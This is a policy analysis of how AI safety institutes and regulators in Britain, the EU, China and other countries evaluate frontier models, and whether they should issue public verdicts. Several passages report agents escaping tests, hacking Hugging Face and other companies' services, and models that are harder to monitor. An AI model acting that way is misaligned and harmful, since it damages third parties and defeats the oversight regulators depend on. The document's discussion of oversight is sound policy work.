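Publishing the letter tied AISI closely to the prime minister's policy. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter's date. By Monday he had a Cabinet committee, four guardrails and a plan for the G20, so officials had almost certainly begun work on the announcement before the letter was finished. De Zoete and Burnikell may have written the letter partly for that announcement. The government website's entry for the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists Downing Street and Burnham as the senders. That is probably just how the publishing system labels documents, but it doesn't help AISI look separate from the prime minister.

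Burnham also chose to publish advice that supported him. He could have kept a less helpful letter private, so the public can't tell whether AISI's advice to ministers always supports his position. AISI also had an interest in the outcome, since a government that fears AI is likely to want a larger institute to test it. A future prime minister who is less worried about AI might see AISI as part of Burnham's campaign. Before the letter, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

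Some evidence suggests that the concern was AISI's own. In May, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that Leung was also advising Starmer. Her remark suggests that the idea did not come from Burnham, but it is weaker evidence of AISI's distance from Downing Street.

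The best defence of publication is that it opened the advice to scrutiny. If Burnham had only told MPs that his experts were alarmed, nobody outside government could have checked whether he was exaggerating. Critics of the published letter could see how uncertain the directors were and how much they relied on the companies' figures. These admissions weakened the case for urgent action, which suggests that Downing Street did not rewrite the letter for effect. Burnham was also more careful with his scientists' words than Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had been with CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Publication also lets MPs ask Burnham what he did about the warning.

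MPs had little chance to question Burnham about the evidence that afternoon. Downing Street put AISI's letter online at about 3.25 pm, and Self was already reporting Burnham's remarks to the committee at 3.49 pm. Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) went online at 7.49 pm. If AISI's letter had been published in the morning, MPs could have asked him about the evidence as well as his plans.

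Some news reports were also less cautious than the directors. Polish Express's *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* reported that Burnham's advisers thought the technology was close to escaping human control. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026) had a headline about a letter sending chills down people's spines. The letter was public, so readers could check these reports against it, though most presumably didn't.

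### Reactions to early December

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. He had spoken to Burnham two days earlier, but neither man is known to have linked the delay to AISI's warning. Polish Express described the postponement as a delay to the model's release. The difference matters because a company that postpones only a release can go on using the model for its own research.

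Stuart Harvey, the head of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, since developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily. This would make the second guardrail easier to enforce. But developers can also leave Britain out of a launch, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 had shown.

Other critics thought Burnham had been slow. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gave a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years, the prime minister had acknowledged only "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it had taken a cyberattack and AISI's letter to get him "truly exercised". Andrew McDonald of Politico thought the government needed to show it had a grip on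 the issue. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, which collected these views, also reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was advising people to open a second bank account in case of attacks.

President Trump was a larger obstacle to the compact. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham could not impose an agreement on the United States, where the leading developers are based.

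British officials continued to press the case abroad. In early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that no country could make AI safe alone and urged world leaders to act now. Mediafax's *Șefa spionilor britanici avertizează asupra unui pericol uriaș* reported that three American agencies had issued a joint warning the same week about the newest models' ability to get around encryption. The agencies included the NSA and ONCD, the White House office that had reportedly asked for new models to be kept from AISI.

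## The EU AI Office, an evaluator with legal powers

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has had the legal power to demand a model for testing and to fine a developer that refuses. In the first four months, the Commission sent companies questions. No test or order under the new powers had become public by early December.

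The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and chemical or biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the code by July but Meta had not.

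### Four powers and no licence

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

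The access can go well beyond what AISI gets. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can demand access to everything the provider's employees can reach. The provider must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the tests, presumably including some safeguards. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logs so the company does not learn what the testers tried.

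When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer or have had a contract with one in the past 12 months. A strict reading could rule out much of the small field of evaluators, because private ones such as Apollo Research also test models for developers. A company can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

*Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the courts may have to decide how much evidence that takes. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter. *How Much Power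 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a finding that it broke the law.

The Commission can enforce these requests with fines under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, Christoph put the maximum at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

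A developer can launch a model in Europe without a licence from the Commission, whereas in China many services offered to the public must register first. Article 92 does not create a pre-release evaluation stage or require developers to delay a launch until the Commission has a result, although The Next Web wrote that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models "before regional release". The office would have to consult the AI Board, request access and run its tests, which would probably take weeks. Unless the office started well before the launch, the model would be on sale before the tests were finished.

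The Commission's procedural rules let it keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the provider appears at first examination to have broken the Act, so an alarming test result would not be enough by itself. This power may also be open to challenge, because it appears in rules that the Commission adopted and Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures.

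The European Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about how early in a model's life the Act applies. Four members, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. On his reading, the Act would cover an agent that escaped from a test and hacked a European company, but it is less clear that it would cover a dangerous model that stayed inside its developer's test system.

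### What the Commission can say

*Article 78* requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, security interests, and the conduct of inspections, investigations and audits. *Recital 167*, the European Commission's explanatory note to the Act, adds "the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings".

In a formal case, these rules let the Commission disclose material that a company calls confidential if it decides that the material is not a secret or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company gets a week to object. If the Commission overrules the objection, it must give at least another week's notice before disclosing the material. A score such as the invented model Larch's 4 out of 10 is hardly a trade secret, so confidentiality alone would not always justify withholding it.

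Companies' rights of defence are a stronger reason for caution. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, including reasons for a decision against them and, unless the matter is urgent, a chance to respond first. A company facing a fine can also see redacted versions of the documents the Commission relies on. Suppose a commissioner called Larch dangerous on television while its developer was still writing its reply. The developer could argue in the EU's courts that the Commission had already made up its mind, and an otherwise sound case might fail. An early comment could also reveal which evidence the investigators were looking for.

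AISI reports findings but stays neutral on verdicts, because of its mandate and its need for developers' goodwill. The AI Office has reason to withhold its findings during a case, but the Commission has to explain what was wrong if it then fines the provider or demands a recall. The AI Office's reticence should therefore last only as long as the case, while AISI's neutrality is indefinite.

The public may not see the explanation, however, because Articles 91 to 93 and the procedural rules don't require the Commission to publish its decisions. The rules do let the Commission ask companies to identify the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests that it expects to publish the rest. If the AI Office examines a model and settles its concerns in private talks, it could stay silent indefinitely.

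The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more encouraging. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and Christoph notes that it published preliminary findings in its early cases. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. A regulator can evidently name the company and the complaint while a case is open without announcing the outcome in advance.

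### A panel that can raise the alarm

The Act also gives outside scientists a way to raise concerns. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, for renewable two-year terms. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). On a full panel, that is 31 votes. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work.

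Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The scientists on the panel raise a suspicion and the Commission decides what to do about it, so panel members can warn about a model without weighing what its withdrawal would cost European businesses. After an alert, the Commission also can't easily claim that nobody told it. AISI's directors had a similar division of labour with Andy Burnham when they wrote to him in November, though their letter was about AI in general and an alert would be about a particular model.

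Burnham published that letter, but Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert. The panel sends alerts through a secure interface, and its members have signed declarations of confidentiality. No alert had become public by early December 2026, and the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, does not mention one. This is only weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because an alert could remain secret. If the Commission received one and ignored it, the European Parliament might never find out.

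The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The Commission's page lists these subjects but gives no conclusions.

Before the Commission chose the panel's members, member states pressed for at least one expert from each country and for four-fifths of the seats to go to experts from the EU and four neighbouring states. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models. Both countries have seats on the final panel, but it also includes several prominent AI safety researchers, so the quotas did not produce the panel of generalists he feared.

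### Questions, but no known tests

The Commission was already cautious before its powers took effect. On 31 July officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before these became public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the attack on Hugging Face had been "silence". Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI wanted regulators to use the new powers early because she thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

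The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. He found them more complicated than the title suggested. The Commission asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after launch. In October it cited the replies as evidence that its rules were working, but Regnier declined to give details.

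On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admits that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and says that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

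Virkkunen said it was also possible to open investigations, which implies that the Commission had not yet opened one. By early December, there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. The office was still working out some of its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations", presumably tests by people working inside a developer.

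The Commission has talked about companies and incidents but has not publicly judged whether any particular model is safe enough. In an August interview, Virkkunen called loss of control one of the most serious security risks without naming a product (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In November she described agents escaping from tests and damaging other companies' services. An AI Office official had earlier commented on Mythos Preview's capabilities, but the office had no access to the model at the time.

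AISI, which has no legal powers, published detailed findings on three named models between August and December. Europeans and the wider public therefore learned far more about the newest models from AISI than from the AI Office, which does have legal powers. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because AISI had been testing models for nearly three years and did not have to worry about harming a future court case. But the office had no known open case to cite as a reason for its silence.

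Campaign groups including The Future Society asked EU leaders in November to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims such as test results. Checking them would require access, which the new powers do not always secure. An EU official, speaking anonymously, conceded that delays like the one over Mythos could recur. The Act gives the Commission authority over companies that offer models in the EU, so the Commission has much less power over a model that its developer keeps in America.

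### Staff and independence

The AI Office had around 125 staff in October. Benifei said this was nowhere near enough for the risks, and asked the Commission to guarantee the office more technical staff, political backing and "operational independence". Christoph had warned in May that the unit for models with systemic risk was small and that few outside evaluators were qualified to help it. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office's staff also have other work, including promoting innovation and helping companies apply the Act.

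The Commission has responded partly by hiring. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The channel may be especially useful to a small office, because a developer's employees may know about a dangerous test result that the company has not reported.

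Recruitment does not address the worry about independence. The AI Office investigates, but the Commission decides on fines and recalls. The Commission also wants more European companies to build and use AI, and it has to manage a difficult relationship with Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, so commissioners could be tempted to delay an AI case for reasons unrelated to the model.

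There is no public evidence that they have done so, and the Google fine shows that the Commission will act against a large American company. Regnier has defended the AI Act as "fully fit for purpose" and told Europeans that they can "feel safe at home". Those statements answer the charge that the law is too weak, but Benifei's main concern was whether the office would have the staff and the freedom to enforce it.

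## China's approval rules and the institutes of other countries

In China, a company usually needs the government's acceptance before it can open a chatbot to the public. British, American and EU law contain no such requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can delay a launch until it is satisfied, but it looks mainly at whether a chatbot's answers are politically and legally acceptable. Other Chinese bodies do most of the work on severe risks such as cyberattacks, and they mostly do research and write guidance. The newer safety institutes in countries such as Japan, Canada and India also mostly do research and write guidance.

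### From application to filing number

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could sway opinion or get people to act together. A laboratory that builds a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt, even if the model is dangerous.

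On paper, the filing requirement looks like a duty to notify, because the procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms that let companies file up to ten working days after launch. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the practice for chatbots is stricter.

The company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot or image generator, it then sends the authorities a report on its own safety tests, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the CAC's provincial office accounts to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes several times. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company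 must display the filing number and the model's name in its product.

The lawyers disagreed about who ran the tests. Some said that provincial offices did, others that these offices only forwarded the papers to Beijing, and some believed that the CAC had hired outside agencies. The procedure was also changing quickly, so a company applying in 2026 may have a different experience.

Scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only needed to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But a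 company that spends months doing this has no decision to challenge, so it may be worse off than one that is refused.

Companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model go through a lighter local procedure, which the CAC calls registration. A public service that skips filing risks removal, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must check that services comply before listing them. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The CAC can also ask other authorities to block foreign services that break the rules.

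### Testing what a chatbot says

Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials were questioning models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. The official standard for these assessments, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

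At least 90 per cent of a model's answers must be free of all 31 risks, measured before any filter removes bad answers. The standard recommends that the company build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, with at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. Because the 90 per cent is an average, a model can pass despite a serious weakness. If 50 of 2,000 test questions concerned terrorism, the model could answer all 50 badly and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

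A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The standard recommends a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot must therefore give acceptable answers to some questions about Chinese politics, which is harder to train than refusing them all.

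The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. An official could treat instructions for either as a danger to national security or as other illegal content. But the standard's tests measure what a model tells a user, not what it can do with its safeguards off. Larch, the invented model that succeeded in four of ten simulated attacks, could pass these tests if it declined to discuss hacking.

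The standard's independence is also open to question. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose products must meet it, as well as universities and a research institute of the public security ministry. It makes sense to consult developers because they know a lot about how models go wrong, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass. The American research centre that translated the standard doubted how far the authorities could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and updating their models often.

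Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, compared this system with CAISI's new agreements. He argued that officials in both countries want to see powerful models early because enforcement after release may come too late, though he accepted that China's reviews are tied to censorship and America's to national security. He also warned that a safety review can gradually become a licence. That is roughly what had already happened in China, where a filing rule became a condition of launch though its wording had not changed.

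### A verdict without findings

The CAC regularly publishes lists of the services it has accepted. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the first list, in April 2024, gave each model's name, the company or other body that filed it, its location and its number. The lists give no scores or reasons and leave out services that the CAC has not accepted.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice for September and October 2026, added 133 filed services, including three that run on mobile phones and one designed to imitate human interaction. By 31 October, 1,245 services had been filed and another 955 apps had been registered locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The agency accepted almost 500 services in ten months, which suggests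 that most reviews are fairly routine. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) noted that these totals are not counts of China's models or AI companies.

Outsiders cannot work out how many services the CAC has turned away. The Chinese technology news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45 per cent of China's 305 large models had completed filing, but the rest were not necessarily rejected. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Others may have been waiting, or may have been aimed only at business customers.

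The 2023 rules require assessors to protect state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information. That duty could justify withholding a company's test results, but it hardly justifies withholding how many applications are waiting and for how long. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether the CAC is rejecting dangerous products, approving nearly everything or holding some companies back for political reasons.

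A filing number shows Chinese customers that the state has accepted a chatbot service, which is close to a release verdict. AISI gives British customers no equivalent. The Chinese system makes it clear who is responsible for letting a chatbot go online, but customers see no findings, so the public has very little basis for questioning the decision. British readers of AISI's findings can at least argue about whether the developer decided well.

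### Who tests for severe risks in China?

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research organisations, launched in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it China's "self-described counterpart" to the safety institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the association described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with AI security researchers elsewhere, and its website was only in English. This role seems closer to diplomacy than to testing.

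The network has since discussed testing. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records a workshop it organised in Shanghai in July 2026 on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Experts can exchange methods at such meetings, but a developer does not need the network's consent to launch a model.

Many other Chinese bodies have a stake in AI evaluation, including the industry, science, police and state security ministries, the army and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concluded that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI safety, and without such an evaluator American officials may not know which Chinese body could test a model or act on a warning.

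Guidance on severe risks has developed faster than the power to act on them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework that China's most influential AI standards body issued in September 2025, which showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The same body issued a third version a year later, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety organisation that also tests advanced models. That month the newsletter also reported that the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks. If the CAC added these to its assessments, it would have both a test for severe risks and the means to delay a launch.

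Some Chinese researchers want tests of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by people at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Renmin University, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers or governments would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The writers stress that they do not speak for any institution or country. But the conference has close ties to the CAC, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggested that an earlier report in the series could shape the regulator's views.

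For now, a developer's own caution can matter more than the filing rules. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The 2023 rules regulate services and do not mention the publication of weights. Filing is therefore poorly suited to open-weight releases, which the state would find hardest to reverse and in which Chinese companies have been particularly active.

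### Seven smaller institutes

Outside China, the governments that followed Britain and America mostly set up institutes to do similar research, without any power over launches. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024, Japan had the only other institute that closely resembled the British and American ones. Singapore had given the role to an existing research centre, Canada had announced money but few details, and France was putting more emphasis on innovation. South Korea, India and Australia joined later. The table shows the arrangements each government announced when it set up its institute, except that it includes South Korea's later statute. Some of the other arrangements may also have changed since they were announced.

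| Country and date | Parent or host body | Legal basis | Main work announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries involved | Government decision | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming |
| Singapore, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research and testing methods |
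| Canada, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government programme | Research, partly through outside institutes |
| South Korea, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Evaluation, research and policy support |
| India, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme | Research projects at universities and other partners |
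| France, January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Government decision; no separate legal entity | Coordination of existing state laboratories |
| Australia, November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Testing, and advice to regulators and ministers |

The choice of host affects what an institute can do. Singapore's is at a university, which helps with research but gives it no authority over companies. France's brings together existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory, so it can draw on experienced testers without recruiting its own. India's institute spreads its work across many partners. Araujo and colleagues had noted that Indian discussions of AI paid as much attention to health, farming and education as to safety,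 and predicted that institutes that worked on both safety and the benefits of AI might appeal to developing countries.

None of these institutes has the power, as a safety institute, to make a foreign developer hand over an unreleased model. All seven reportedly had no access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and none had Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it in September. The smaller institutes may have private arrangements for other models, but for the most dangerous ones they have had to rely on what developers and AISI chose to publish.

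### What South Korea's AI Basic Act adds

South Korea has gone further than the other six in legislating duties for advanced models. Its AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety research institute. This gives the institute a statutory basis, which AISI still lacks.

The Act also places duties on developers of the largest systems, which the accompanying decree defines as those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Only the most expensive models reach this threshold. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The minister can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them.

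A company does not need permission to launch, and the penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That amount is negligible for an American developer that spends billions of dollars on a model. The reports could matter more than the fines because, like an alert from the EU's scientific panel, they would make it harder for the government to claim it was unaware of a problem. But under the Act the minister makes the decision, so the institute's scientists can advise without having to issue a public verdict themselves.

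### Joint tests of methods

The institutes also work together in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For its first joint test, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and disclosed the model's name. The model had been public since July 2024, so the test could not affect Meta's decision to launch it.

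The teams tested Llama's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent information missing from a text it was given. They were more interested in whether different institutes could get the same results than in how well Llama performed. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques companies use to make a model run more efficiently. If two governments report different scores for the same model, they may therefore have tested it differently or rented it from different suppliers.

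In 2025, Singapore led a larger exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm, but so did the AI grader's reliability.

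An unreliable grader can make a model look safer in one language than in another. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu, and that the grader catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers in English but only 60 per cent in Telugu. If it never wrongly flags a harmless answer, it will report harmful-answer rates of 9.5 per cent in English and 6 per cent in Telugu. The participants recommended translations that take account of local culture, clearer instructions for human graders and more thorough checks on the prompts given to AI graders. These lessons apply to any model, and an institute can follow them without judging a particular product.

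### Why the release question rarely arises

An institute that writes guidance can usually avoid the question of whether a model should be released, because its work is not tied to a launch date. A guide to red-teaming is equally useful before and after a launch. It also applies to every company, so none can complain that the government has singled out its product. If a journalist asks whether an unreleased model is safe, an institute that has not seen it can honestly say that it does not know.

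This protects an institute's neutrality and takes away little of its independence, but it also limits what the public can hold the institute to account for. Nobody can blame Canada's institute for failing to warn about a model it never had access to. Parliament can still ask whether the institute requested access and whether its guidance changed what companies do.

Access to unreleased models would end this comfortable position fastest. An institute that found a serious danger three weeks before launch would have to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. A domestic developer with a model near the frontier could have the same effect, because the government would have more influence over the company and more to lose from criticising it. France and South Korea, which both have ambitious AI companies, could face this sooner than Canada or Australia.

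A law that required a test result before launch would make the question unavoidable, even if a minister took the final decision. Few governments are ready for such a law. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' arrangements up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and on checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. A country that passed such a law before it had enough testers would have to delay launches, accept the developer's own results or rely on another government's.

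## The arguments for neutrality and for public verdicts, and proposals for reform

Unlike the smaller institutes, AISI and CAISI regularly have to choose between staying neutral and giving a public verdict. Some arguments for neutrality are much stronger than others, and several support only a narrower position.

### Arguments for neutrality

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. Suppose Larch, the invented model, fails all 100 attempts at a simulated attack. A model that succeeds once in every 100 tries on average would still fail all 100 about 37 per cent of the time, and an attacker who used it 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

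Evaluators have good reason never to call a model "safe", but they could still advise against release. If they gave only warnings, however, readers would soon treat the lack of a warning as a pass. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in their plan for private evaluators, which counts "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. An evaluator could then choose between "we advise against release" and "we cannot tell". The second would probably be much more common, and developers would not want to advertise it.

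A favourable verdict could also shift responsibility from the developer to the state. If AISI called Larch safe enough and a criminal then used it to shut down a hospital, the developer would cite AISI in its defence. Developers who expected this protection might spend less on their own tests. Connecticut has already created a mild version of this incentive. Under a law it passed in May 2026, companies that pass a check by a state-approved private evaluator can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

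Legislators could reduce the problem by stating that a favourable verdict is no defence in court. The argument counts only against favourable verdicts, because a developer that released a model despite an unfavourable one would find it harder to blame anyone else.

Another fear is that an evaluator that criticises a release will lose access to the next model. The clearest evidence that this worry affects what testers write comes from private evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that both stood by their findings. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. AISI has made no such admission, and it has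 published several findings that were probably unwelcome to developers.

But an evaluator that fears losing access has as much reason to soften a finding as to withhold a verdict. If the fear is justified, neutrality gives only limited protection, and a legal right of access would be a better remedy.

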